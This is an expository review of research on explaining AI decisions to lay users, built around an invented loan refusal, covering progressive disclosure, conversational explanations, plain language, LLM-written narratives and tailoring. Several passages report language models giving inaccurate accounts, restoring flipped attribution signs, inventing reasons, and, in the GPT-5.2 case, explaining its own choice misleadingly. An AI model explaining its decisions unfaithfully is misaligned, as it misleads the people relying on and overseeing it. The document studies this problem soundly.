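Not everyone will read a pair of explanations, since it is longer than either one alone. During the research for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. The paper therefore recommends giving the core information first and offering more detail to those who want it. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure and have used it since the Xerox Star, an early office computer. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) applies it to explanations of AI, partly because people explain things to one another only when the situation calls for it.

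Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested the approach with 32 participants, who used explanations to assess AI systems. The explanations described the data used to train a system, including how people had collected it and what it was meant for. The four versions were either summarized or detailed, and appeared either all at once or in parts that participants opened themselves.

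The workshop paper *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026) reports that detailed explanations led to higher ratings of trust, fairness and understanding. Participants preferred them even though they required more mental effort, which was moderate, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Revealing the explanation in steps did not reliably reduce the effort, although participants felt that they learned more. With only 32 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction.

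To check understanding more directly, Anik and Bunt asked participants to list the system's advantages and disadvantages, and assessed how accurate the lists were. They consider this a limited measure because participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also noticed that people read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others, and warn that readers may have felt they understood more than they did. Summaries sometimes left people uncertain, which may have been appropriate. In the health experiment, the participants who recognised what they couldn't infer were often the less confident ones.

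Anik gives a different account on a project page about the same study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*. In that account, detailed step-by-step explanations produced the best critiques and took about as much effort as summaries. Users preferred summaries and were more comfortable with them, but did not evaluate the system any better with them. The published abstract contradicts the page on effort and preference and mentions no advantage in the critiques, so the paper is the safer guide. In both accounts, summaries were inadequate for judging the system.

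Someone also has to decide what goes in the first layer. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of explanations for novices, arranged information in three levels, with the more detailed and difficult material in the second and third. Some participants said the information most important to them was in the third. Several answered the study's questions by intuition instead of searching the explanations. If the bank's first layer says only "Your debt was too high", an applicant who stops there will be as misinformed as if the other layers did not exist.

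### Answering follow-up questions

A conversation can also provide detail on request, without requiring a designer to predict the order in which people will want it. But the system has to determine which explanation would answer each question. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, used a language model to translate typed questions into commands. For "What if I had owed 5,000 less?", the commands would select the applicant, lower the debt and run the prediction again. The program carries out these three operations and puts the result into a reply. It also stores the previous selection, so the user can follow up with "And what if I had earned more?"

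The best language model tested translated 64 to 77 per cent of test questions exactly right, depending on the dataset, but only 24 to 51 per cent of those that combined operations in ways absent from its training examples. Current language models would presumably do much better, but the type of error is still relevant. The researchers prevented the model from producing invalid commands, so a mistranslated question could still return a correct answer to a different question. A user might not notice, just as an applicant might not notice that the bank had compared them with the wrong neighbour.

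He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, matched five common questions to explanation methods. Four of them would work like this for the invented loan:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What mattered most in this decision? | Feature attribution | Income, then debt, then time in the job |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Counterfactual | About 3,333 less debt, or one of the equally small alternatives |
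| What would happen with different details? | Running the system again | With 5,000 less debt, the score is 8.5 and the bank approves |
| How does debt affect decisions in general? | Chart of the prediction as debt varies | Each extra 10,000 takes three points off the score |

The fifth question, about the sequence of steps behind the decision, leads to a path through a decision tree.

### Does conversation help?

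The most encouraging experiment is by Mindlin and colleagues, who asked 200 lay users to predict how a model would classify people by income. One group chose questions from a list and got the answers in a chat window, while the other got all the same answers in a report. The group that chose its questions was later significantly better at predicting the model's decisions without help. Because the content was the same, the benefit must have come from how it was presented. People may have gained from choosing, or just from reading one answer at a time. Nobody typed a question, so the result doesn't show that free conversation is better than a good menu.

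Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested free conversation. They asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals with help from a model they had deliberately weakened by training it on little data. Everyone saw charts of how each input affected the model's predictions. One group could ask an assistant based on a language model about the charts, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. Participants then made predictions without the assistant or the page and answered questions about the model.

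| Measure | Assistant | Fixed page |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals (the model's own was about 121) | 101 | 98 |
| Correct answers about how the model worked | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it went wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of the differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but 42 people are too few to rule out a useful effect. The fixed page was also hard to improve on, since the researchers had based it partly on questions that people commonly asked in a pretest. There was no group without either kind of help, so we can't tell whether both kinds were useful or neither was.

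A study by He and colleagues found a more serious problem. Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group received only the advice. The others could also consult explanations, either on a dashboard, in a chat with fixed options, in a version of that chat that referred to the user's own criteria, or in a free conversation with an assistant based on GPT-4.

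| Help with the AI's advice | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | Gave up a wrong first answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% |
| Chat with fixed options | 23% | 60% |
| Chat that referred to the user's criteria | 26% | 52% |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 11% | 48% |

Every kind of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer, and the effect was significantly larger with GPT-4 than with the dashboard. Only the chat with fixed options made people significantly more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group averaged below the AI's own accuracy of 70 per cent.

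The GPT-4 group also did worst at naming the inputs that had mattered most to the AI, despite spending the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. They write in their abstract that the chat gave users a better understanding than the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference.

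The percentages are less precise than they look because each participant judged only ten applicants, the AI was wrong about at most three of them, and only some participants began with the right answer in those cases. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the study. Newer assistants may describe a model's reasons more accurately than GPT-4 did, but if the answers persuaded people because they were fluent, better writing could make the over-reliance worse.

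A refused applicant already has the decision, so they wouldn't be choosing whether to follow the AI's advice. For them, the risk equivalent to following wrong advice is that a persuasive conversation would convince them a mistaken refusal was correct, so they wouldn't contest it.

### How many people ask for more?

Detail on request only helps people who request it, and surveys are a poor way to find out how many would. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) cites research in which users tended to say yes when asked if they wanted certain explanations, whether or not they needed them. Another study avoided this problem by making explanations available throughout a program and recording which ones people opened.

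Some people never open the explanations available to them. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) describes six users of a tutoring program who received hints but did not look at the explanations behind them. Some thought the hints were clear enough, and others did not want explanations. Participants in the bike rental experiment made only modest use of the help available, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study and could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. In the chat groups, He and colleagues required people to view at least two kinds of explanation, so their experiment can't show how many would have done so voluntarily.

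Brevity is therefore easiest to defend in the first answer. Readers can get more detail afterwards, but the first answer must not mislead those who stop there. "Your debt was too high for someone with your income and time in the job" is still one sentence, and it no longer suggests that income didn't matter. The applicant can then ask for the amounts.

People with something at stake may ask more often than participants in experiments, but none of these studies followed people who had actually been refused a loan. A bank could count how many applicants ask a second question. It would also need to test whether those who don't ask understood the first answer, because an applicant who has misread it may see no reason to ask.

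## Does plain language help?

It seems hard to dispute that lay users want plain words. Putting an explanation into plain language may involve four different changes: renaming the inputs, removing the numbers, turning a table into sentences, and adding a reason why an input matters. Renaming inputs and replacing a table with sentences can leave the content unchanged. Removing numbers takes some of the content away, and adding a reason introduces content that wasn't in the original attribution.

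Compared with the average approved applicant, the invented bank's applicant had contributions of −2 for income, −1.5 for debt and −1 for years in the job. In plain words, the letter could read:

> We turned down your loan. You earn less than the average person we lend to. You also owe more, and you have spent less time in your job.

This version fixes one fault of the original. Some people in the credit card interviews took a minus sign as advice to raise the input, but nobody would take "you owe more" as advice to borrow. But this version no longer shows the applicant that income counted twice as much as time in the job, and it still leaves out the pass mark.

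Small changes of wording can also make a true sentence false. An applicant who earns less than the average approved customer doesn't necessarily "earn less than most people we lend to". If four approved customers earn 35,000 and one earns 110,000, their average is 50,000, but an applicant on 40,000 earns more than most of them. Adding "because people who are new to a job are more likely to lose it" gives the applicant a reason that isn't in the scoring rule, which only adds a point per year.

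### When readers don't understand the input

An explanation can use only common words and still be useless. In *The feature understandability scale for human-centred explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that rejects someone for "low character". Most applicants know what income is, but few could say how the lender defines and measures character, or how much is enough.

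Rossberg and colleagues' Feature Understandability Scale is a questionnaire on whether people understand a single input to a model, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. To develop it, they interviewed six experts, revised the wording with two small groups of laypeople, and then had 1,440 adults rate inputs from hiring, medicine and lending, including debt and credit score. They used half the ratings to find which items belonged together and the other half to confirm the result. The final version has eight items for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones, each answered from 1 to 5. An input's score is its average rating.

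*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a later pilot in which people rated the inputs to a model that predicts whether someone smokes. They gave the worst rating to "hearing (left)", although both words are familiar. The researchers suspect that the unit of measurement confused them. Only 54 people took part, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But the explanation makes sense, because a plain name doesn't help a reader who can't tell whether a hearing result of 40 is good.

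Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (October 2026) reported a test with readers in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They trained one model on the five most informative inputs. For a second, they started with eight or nine informative inputs and kept the five that people understood best. In the smoking data, this replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight. Accuracy barely changed in this dataset or in a second one about customers leaving a phone company.

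Sixty people then saw pairs of explanations, one from each model, and picked the one they understood better. They chose the one with the clearer inputs 62 per cent of the time for phone customers and 67 per cent for smokers. Another 59 people rated the explanations on a scale from 10 to 50, and the ratings differed by about 1 point and 0.1 points, neither significant. As in Winikoff's survey, people showed a preference when they compared explanations directly but not when they rated them. The study measured which explanations people felt they understood, since it didn't ask them to predict anything.

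This method changes the model as well as the words. A bank that scores applicants on "character" would have to build a system that uses something else before it refuses anyone, because a better synonym wouldn't fix its refusal letters.

### What a readability formula measures

Writers often check plain language with a formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

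grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A formal version of the letter with the same content would be: "The application was unsuccessful because income and employment duration were below the average for approved applicants, while existing indebtedness exceeded it."

| | Formal version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 21 | 28 |
| Sentences | 1 | 3 |
| Syllables | 46 | 32 |
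| Sentence part of the formula | 0.39 × 21 = 8.19 | 0.39 × 9.33 = 3.64 |
| Word part of the formula | 11.8 × 2.19 = 25.85 | 11.8 × 1.14 = 13.49 |
| Grade | 18.4 | 1.5 |

The formal version is written at a postgraduate reading level, and the plain one at the level of a child in the first years of school. Using shorter words, such as "owe" instead of "indebtedness", accounts for almost three quarters of the drop, more than splitting the sentence does.

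The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables. If the bank writes "you also owe less" instead of "you also owe more", the letter becomes false but its grade stays at 1.5. "Your character is too low" gets a grade of 2.9, although the applicant would learn nothing from it. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) adds that such formulas cannot distinguish one genre of text from another, such as a list of facts from a connected account.

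### How a language model turns attributions into a story

Older programs produced sentences by filling in templates, such as "X is the most important feature and has a negative influence on the prediction." Researchers now often have a large language model write a narrative, meaning a connected text that relates the inputs to each other and to the decision. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, do this for people whom a model has refused credit, among other cases:

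1. The prediction model estimates a probability, such as a 70 per cent risk that the applicant won't repay, and a threshold turns it into a decision.
2. SHAP calculates each input's contribution. A program ranks the contributions by size, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top three.
3. The program assembles a prompt. It contains background on the data, an explanation of SHAP values, the applicant's details next to the averages for accepted applicants, the probability and threshold, the three contributions, and instructions on content and style.
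4. The language model writes the text.

One resulting letter is far easier to follow than a SHAP value of +0.135. It tells the applicant that the main problem was a repayment period of 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants, and that their credit history counted in their favour.

Most errors enter in the last step, where the language model may put the inputs in the wrong order, misstate a value, or reverse a sign, so that something in the applicant's favour becomes a reason for refusal. Reversed signs are the most worrying because they tend to sound right. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave four language models attributions with every sign flipped, so that scoring goals, for example, seemed to hurt a football team's chances of an award. The models should have reported the flipped signs, but they restored the sensible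 ones in roughly 15 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With genuine attributions, their signs were wrong at most 4 per cent of the time. Newer models may follow the numbers more closely, but language models in general have learned associations about subjects such as football and loans, and these can override the attributions they are given.

This could easily happen at the invented bank. When the bank compared the applicant with people who had only just passed, the applicant's debt counted in their favour, at +1.5. Because debt usually hurts applicants, a language model might write that it counted against this one, and few readers would object.

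Such errors may also affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues used five language models to generate narratives explaining unfavourable decisions in lending, employment and education. Some narratives contained plausible but false statements, triggered by particular input values. Those values were more common in some social groups, so the errors were too. Using a more faithful language model removed this disparity. When the prompt disclosed a characteristic such as sex or age, some groups also received less explanation or a more negative tone. Leaving the characteristic out mostly solved that problem.

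Language models make up explanations partly because designers ask them for reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instructed the models to suggest why an input might have had its effect. SHAP doesn't provide that information, so the models had to draw on general knowledge.

### Scoring the story

Cedro and Martens want more of this storytelling because, they argue, a list of contributions leaves readers to work out the connections themselves. They say a good narrative has a continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. In April 2026 they proposed seven automatic measures of these properties, which they call narrativity.

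Most of the measures rely on perplexity, a number that is high when a language model finds the words of a text hard to predict. To test for continuous structure, for example, they shuffle the sentences and calculate how much the perplexity rises:

continuous structure rate = (perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) ÷ perplexity in order

For a sample narrative about a loan applicant, perplexity rose 52%, from 15.10 to 22.89. For a plain list of the same contributions, it rose 40%, from 4.65 to 6.49. Sentence order apparently mattered more in the narrative. Across six datasets, the seven measures separated narratives from templates more consistently than older measures of text quality.

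Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately empty explanation to show how little the older measures detect. It includes the words "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction", and it matched or beat a real narrative on most of those measures. Some of Cedro and Martens's own measures may be no better. One of them, the fluency-diversity rate, squares the share of two-word sequences that are distinct and divides the result by the logarithm of the perplexity. From their reported figures, the empty text scores 0.94² ÷ ln 17.37 = 0.31, the same as the real narrative.

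The measures also don't assess whether a narrative is true. Several of the sample texts concern a 22-year-old who rents her home and whom the model rated a good risk. According to the attribution, only the size of the loan raised her predicted risk, while her age, her renting and the length of the loan all lowered it. Yet in one text her youth raises the risk, and in another her renting does. A third ends with speculation about "broader trends where responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers", which the attribution doesn't support. The study had no readers take part, so it can't show whether people understand high-scoring texts any better.

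### Checking the text against the numbers

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues developed a way to find such errors automatically. A language model reads the finished narrative and records, for each input, its place in the order, its direction and any value mentioned. Ordinary code then compares this record with the original attribution. Suppose that the invented bank's language model produced this letter:

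> Your debt of 10,000 was the main problem. Your income of 40,000 also counted against you. Your two years in the job helped, because settled workers tend to repay their loans.

The check against the first attribution would come out as follows:

| Input | Place in the letter | Place in the attribution | Direction in the letter | Direction in the attribution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 2 (error) | Against | Against | Correct |
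| Income | 2 | 1 (error) | Against | Against | Correct |
| Years in job | 3 | 3 | In favour | Against (error) | Correct |

The method seems accurate. When the researchers scrambled the attributions behind 60 narratives, it flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that members of the research team had written by hand, and 7 of those 8 contained a mistake or an ambiguous statement, so people evidently make these errors too when they turn numbers into prose.

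He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use the check to correct the text. After each draft, the program lists the inputs whose order, sign or value the draft gets wrong, and the language model revises it. Of the five language models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 90 per cent fewer unfaithful narratives after three rounds. However, an error that the extracting model misses would remain after every round.

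The remark about settled workers passes the check because there is nothing to compare it with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad reasons by measuring their perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds the text less likely. When they rewrote 47 reasons to sound less sensible, perplexity fell for only five, so the measure was usually right. But it did not reliably identify the narratives with flipped signs, probably because the language models had found sensible-sounding reasons for those too. A reason that sounds sensible may also have played no part in the decision.

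### Sentences against highlighted words

Online shoppers preferred explanations in sentences to highlighted words by a wide margin in a study by Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (October 2026), *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. The 166 participants saw six product reviews that an AI system had classified as real or fake, each with two explanations beside it. One was the review itself with the influential words coloured red or green. The other was a short list of reasons in everyday language, for instance that the reviewer had bought the product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and also as a birthday gift for a son.

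Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (sentences much better):

| Quality | Average | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

An effect size of 0.8 usually counts as large. The separate rows are less informative than they seem, because satisfaction and ease of understanding correlated at about 0.99. People who liked an explanation apparently rated it well on nearly everything. In the comments, many participants called the highlighting arbitrary, though a few valued its speed. Some found the sentences too long and suggested combining them with highlighting.

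Plain language can't account for the whole result, because the two explanations also differed in content. The highlighting showed which words had influenced a specialised classifier. The sentences came from ChatGPT, which had classified the reviews itself, and they cited contradictions and tone, which no single word can convey. A fairer test of wording would have put the classifier's own evidence into sentences. Naveed and colleagues accept that the comparison is specific to this task, and expect highlighting to work better in tasks where single words are decisive, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

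Naveed and colleagues also designed the sentences to match what readers already believed. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, and then instructed ChatGPT to reason from the same clues, such as excessive detail or a promotional tone. In a further prompt, they asked it for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". They did not test whether the reasons matched what had driven the classification, or whether participants became better at spotting fakes. Some of the clues may be wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but found out during the interview that this was not always so. An explanation based on that belief would be easy to accept and would reinforce the mistake.

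### What the law requires

European law requires explanations to be both plain and accurate. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to tell people how their data is used in "clear and plain language". In 2025, the EU Court of Justice applied this to automated credit assessments in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22). It held that customers are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This rules out both a readable explanation that doesn't describe the procedure used and the algorithm on its own. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation for high-risk systems, including credit scoring.

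American credit rules put more weight on specific reasons than on style. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score, so "You scored 7 and needed 8" would not be enough. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, but a lender can follow that advice in language that few applicants understand.

### Fluent but unfaithful

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects how the model works, from plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to a user. Good wording can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. Critics of narratives therefore worry that fluent language will make a false explanation more persuasive than clumsy language would. For example, a refused applicant who finds a SHAP chart confusing may ask for help, but has no reason to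 do so after receiving a clear letter that wrongly says whether a factor helped or hurt the application.

Naveed and colleagues argue that explanations that faithfully reflect a model may mean nothing to users, and that explanations users find helpful may have little to do with the model. They want explanations to be both faithful and helpful, and call for assessing both whether an explanation is consistent with the model and whether users can see why the evidence supports the decision.

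The best reply to the critics is that designers can check faithfulness separately, however fluent the text is. When a language model describes another model's attribution, a program can compare the text with the attribution's numbers before anyone receives the letter. The bank could then choose the clearest wording among the versions that pass. It could also tell the language model to leave out any reason that isn't in the attribution, though this would make the letter less engaging. The comparison assumes that the attribution itself is faithful, and it can't show which baseline the bank should have used. The applicant can't repeat the comparison, since they have the letter but not the numbers.

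The reply is weaker when a language model both makes the decision and explains it, because there may be no attribution to compare the explanation with. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) examined language models that classified financial data. Some models' explanations gave an input a positive effect when its SHAP values were strongly negative. The models seemed to infer the effect from the input's name. If so, a clear name such as "debt" may help the reader but also give the model more to guess from.

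Researchers can still test such explanations by checking whether they help predict the model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models read a language model's explanation and tried to predict what it would do in a related case. About 7 per cent of explanations from leading models, and about 15 per cent from two small ones, misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The explanation was short, clear and free of jargon, but the researchers could tell it was wrong only by testing the second case.

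## Should explanations be tailored to the user?

Even a plain and accurate letter won't suit every reader, because readers differ in what they already know and what they want to do next. Suppose a bank writes, "Your debt of 10,000 took three points off your score." An applicant who had forgotten about an old credit card learns something from this. One who has just drawn up a budget already knows about the debt and wants to know how much of it to pay off. An auditor checking for age discrimination learns that debt affects the score, but not whether age does.

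Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that being an explanation is "an interaction" that depends on the user's needs, knowledge and goals, not a property of a statement. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) similarly point out in *Explainable AI* that the rules of conversation require speakers to say only what is relevant and only as much as necessary. What is relevant and necessary depends on the listener. Listeners can show what they need by giving a foil, which limits the answer to the comparison they have in mind.

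The bank could give all three readers its scoring rule and pass mark. The auditor could see from them that age plays no part, but the applicants would have to do the arithmetic themselves. Most real models are also too large to print in a letter.

### What people want to find out

Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that can prompt someone to seek an explanation, and match each with a goal. Six of them apply fairly directly to a refused loan:

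| Question | Goal, according to Hoffman and colleagues | Possible answer from the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Satisfaction at understanding the system in general | The scoring rule and the pass mark of 8 |
| What did it just do? | Satisfaction at understanding one decision | It gave the application 7 points and refused it |
| What will it do next? | Trust, based on being able to predict the system | It will refuse the same application again tomorrow |
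| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | Avoiding mistakes | How to correct a debt that the bank has recorded twice |
| What would it have done if x were different? | Resolving curiosity about the system | With 5,000 less debt, it would have approved |
| Why didn't it do z? | Resolving curiosity about one decision | It didn't approve because the score was one point short |

None of the six answers could replace another, which supports the case for tailoring. But the question alone doesn't always determine the best answer. Someone who has been refused a loan and asks "What would it have done if x were different?" probably wants to hear about something they can change, such as their debt. An auditor might ask the same question about the applicant's sex, because the applicant can't change it and the bank shouldn't use it.

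### Why developers are poor judges

The people who build an AI system often decide what its users need from an explanation, which Miller and colleagues think is a mistake. They borrow their argument from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames badly designed software on programmers who design for themselves. Experts on a model can't easily imagine not knowing how it works, so they may leave out what a lay user needs most and include details only another expert could use.

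If developers are poor judges of their own explanations, they should test them on other people. Miller and colleagues looked at a reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 14 relevant papers that proposed something testable, only four used data from studies of human behaviour.

In a much larger count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found an even lower share. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they identified, 128, or 0.7 per cent, had tested their methods on people. The true share must be higher, because their search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" but not "user study". They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. Some of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak, because researchers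 just asked participants whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors.

A lack of testing doesn't prove that developers judge badly. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence. The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone watched videos of three robots trying to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced each action ("I will move right"), and the third gave unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each possible action was.

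Both groups ranked the robot with reasons highest overall, but they disagreed about the other two. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but considered the robot with numbers more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, although few had worked out what the numbers meant. The other group generally preferred the announcements, which they took as confirmation that the robot was doing what it should. Numbers also impressed some of this group, including one participant who wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

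A developer with the students' tastes might add numbers to a refusal letter because they look useful. The applicant would learn little from them and would just be left feeling that the bank's system must be clever. Ehsan and colleagues call this mismatch between what the developer intends and what the user perceives the creator-consumer gap. Their results suggest that expertise is an even worse guide than Miller and colleagues claimed, since the students overestimated how useful the numbers were even to themselves.

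The online group's rankings also suggest that lay users don't always want reasons. Except on friendliness, this group showed no significant preference for the robot that gave reasons over the one that only announced its actions. But participants only ranked the robots and never had to predict or correct them. They might have cared more about the reasons if they had had something to lose.

### Role, knowledge, question and traits

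"Tailoring" can refer to at least four practices, which need different information about the reader. The invented bank could tailor its explanations for the applicant and the auditor in any of these ways:

| What the bank adapts to | For the applicant | For the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Reasons for this refusal and ways to get approved | The scoring rule, the pass mark and the decisions on all applications |
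| Knowledge | "You owe more than the average person we lend to" | "Debt contributed −1.5, relative to the average approved applicant" |
| Question | How much debt would I have to pay off? About 3,333 | Does age affect the score? No, only income, debt and years in the job do |
| Individual traits | A chart, for someone who reads slowly | A reminder to read on, for someone who tends to skip appendices |

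Tailoring by role is the easiest, because the bank already knows who is an applicant and who is an auditor. It also has the widest support. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that researchers disagree about what "explainable" means because several communities have a stake in the answer. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues on a simulated system that helps patients and clinicians manage a speech impairment. Participants saw explanations at two levels of detail. Patients preferred the less detailed explanations, and clinicians preferred the more detailed ones.

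However, a person's role is only a rough guide to what they know. A retired accountant whose application the bank refuses has an applicant's goals but may understand the auditor's version. The bank would have to ask about their background or guess it. Tailoring to an applicant's question is easier, because the applicant can state it. To tailor to individual traits, the bank would need a questionnaire or a record of the person's past behaviour, and applicants might reasonably object to either.

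### One prediction, three audiences

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that tailors explanations to the user's role. It predicts whether someone has diabetes or is at risk of a stroke, and explains each prediction separately to patients, clinicians and data scientists. All three explanations are based on the same record, which contains the prediction, the person's measurements and the SHAP values. For each audience, one instance of a language model plans the text and another writes it. A different model then checks the draft against the record and can send it back up to twice if it finds a problem.

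In one case, the checking model rejected a draft for a patient that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction. Both had actually counted against it. The final texts differed considerably between audiences:

| Audience | Average words | Reading grade | Agreement with SHAP on direction | Agreement with SHAP on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 162 | 12.1 | 70% | 79% |
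| Clinicians | 151 | 17.1 | 100% | 99% |
| Data scientists | 232 | 15.7 | 100% | 99% |

The patient texts are the easiest by the readability formula, but they still score at grade 12, the last year of American high school. When the researchers used a much simpler method and just told the language model Gemma to write for a patient, the average was lower, at grade 10.4. When they told it to write for a data scientist, the average was 8.5, lower than for any of the patient texts. A patient is unlikely to find that version easier, so the grade is a poor sign of whether a text suits its audience.

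The difference in order is deliberate. In the patient texts, the system moved factors that patients can change, such as weight, up by an average of 0.6 places, and moved factors such as age down by 0.3. If the invented bank did the same and judged debt easier to change than income, its letter would begin with debt even though income counted more. This would help an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but mislead one who assumes the bank lists the most important reason first. The letter could prevent this by saying that it starts with what the applicant can change.

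The low agreement on direction is harder to defend, because it means readers often couldn't tell correctly from the text whether a factor had raised or lowered the prediction. Some of the disagreement may come from vague wording rather than reversed directions. But when the researchers just told a language model to write for a patient, its texts agreed with SHAP on direction 99 per cent of the time, so a text can suit patients without losing this information.

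It is also unclear whether the intended readers benefited. Three other language models identified every text's audience correctly. They ranked the patient and clinician texts above all the alternatives, but for data scientists they ranked the output of simpler prompts higher. Only 15 people took part in the human evaluation, five for each audience, and the "patients" were laypeople. On average, the lay group rated their understanding of the factors behind the prediction 4.2 out of 5, but gave only 3.0 for whether the explanation increased their trust. Since each group read only the texts written for it, the evaluation can't show whether laypeople would have understood the clinicians' version less well.

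### Do individual traits matter?

Tailoring explanations to personality and similar traits is more contested. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ask whether research on it is worth pursuing. They recruited 149 people to check internet comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the system highlighted the ten words that had mattered most and showed their weights in a bar chart. After 20 minutes, participants took a test, marked out of 15, on how the system worked.

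The researchers then looked for links between the results and participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to new ideas were related to test scores. Scores were about half a mark lower for each additional ten years of age and for each extra point on a seven-point scale of openness. Age and personality together explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The researchers also doubt the result for openness, because their short personality questionnaire may not have measured it well.

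Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different. They recommend concentrating on larger groups whose needs designers haven't yet met, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. Their study can't test that recommendation directly, because few participants had much experience with AI. But its results cast doubt on the idea that designers could improve explanations simply by asking for someone's gender or personality.

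A more basic limitation of the study is that everyone saw the same kind of explanation. Suppose that fast and slow readers both average 9 marks with highlighted words, but that fast readers would average 12 with a paragraph and slow readers 12 with a diagram. The experiment would show no link between reading speed and understanding, even though tailoring would help both groups. Conversely, a difference between groups doesn't mean that tailoring would help. Older participants did worse on the test, but they might have done worse with any explanation, and the results don't show which one would help them.

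Tailoring is worthwhile if a change in the explanation helps some people more than others, or harms some of them. *Toward Personalized XAI* reports such a pattern for a tutoring program that gives students hints on solving logical problems. When the program also explained why it had given the hints, good readers found them less confusing, but weaker readers found them more confusing, probably because the explanations contained a lot of text. According to Bahel and colleagues, the same research found that the explanations helped less conscientious students learn more but led highly conscientious students to learn less.

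Bahel and colleagues used these results to redesign the program for students who scored low on conscientiousness and on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy demanding mental work. These students seemed likely to benefit from explanations but unlikely to open them. The new version automatically opened the first page of the explanation with each hint. If students tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. The researchers didn't simplify or reword the explanations.

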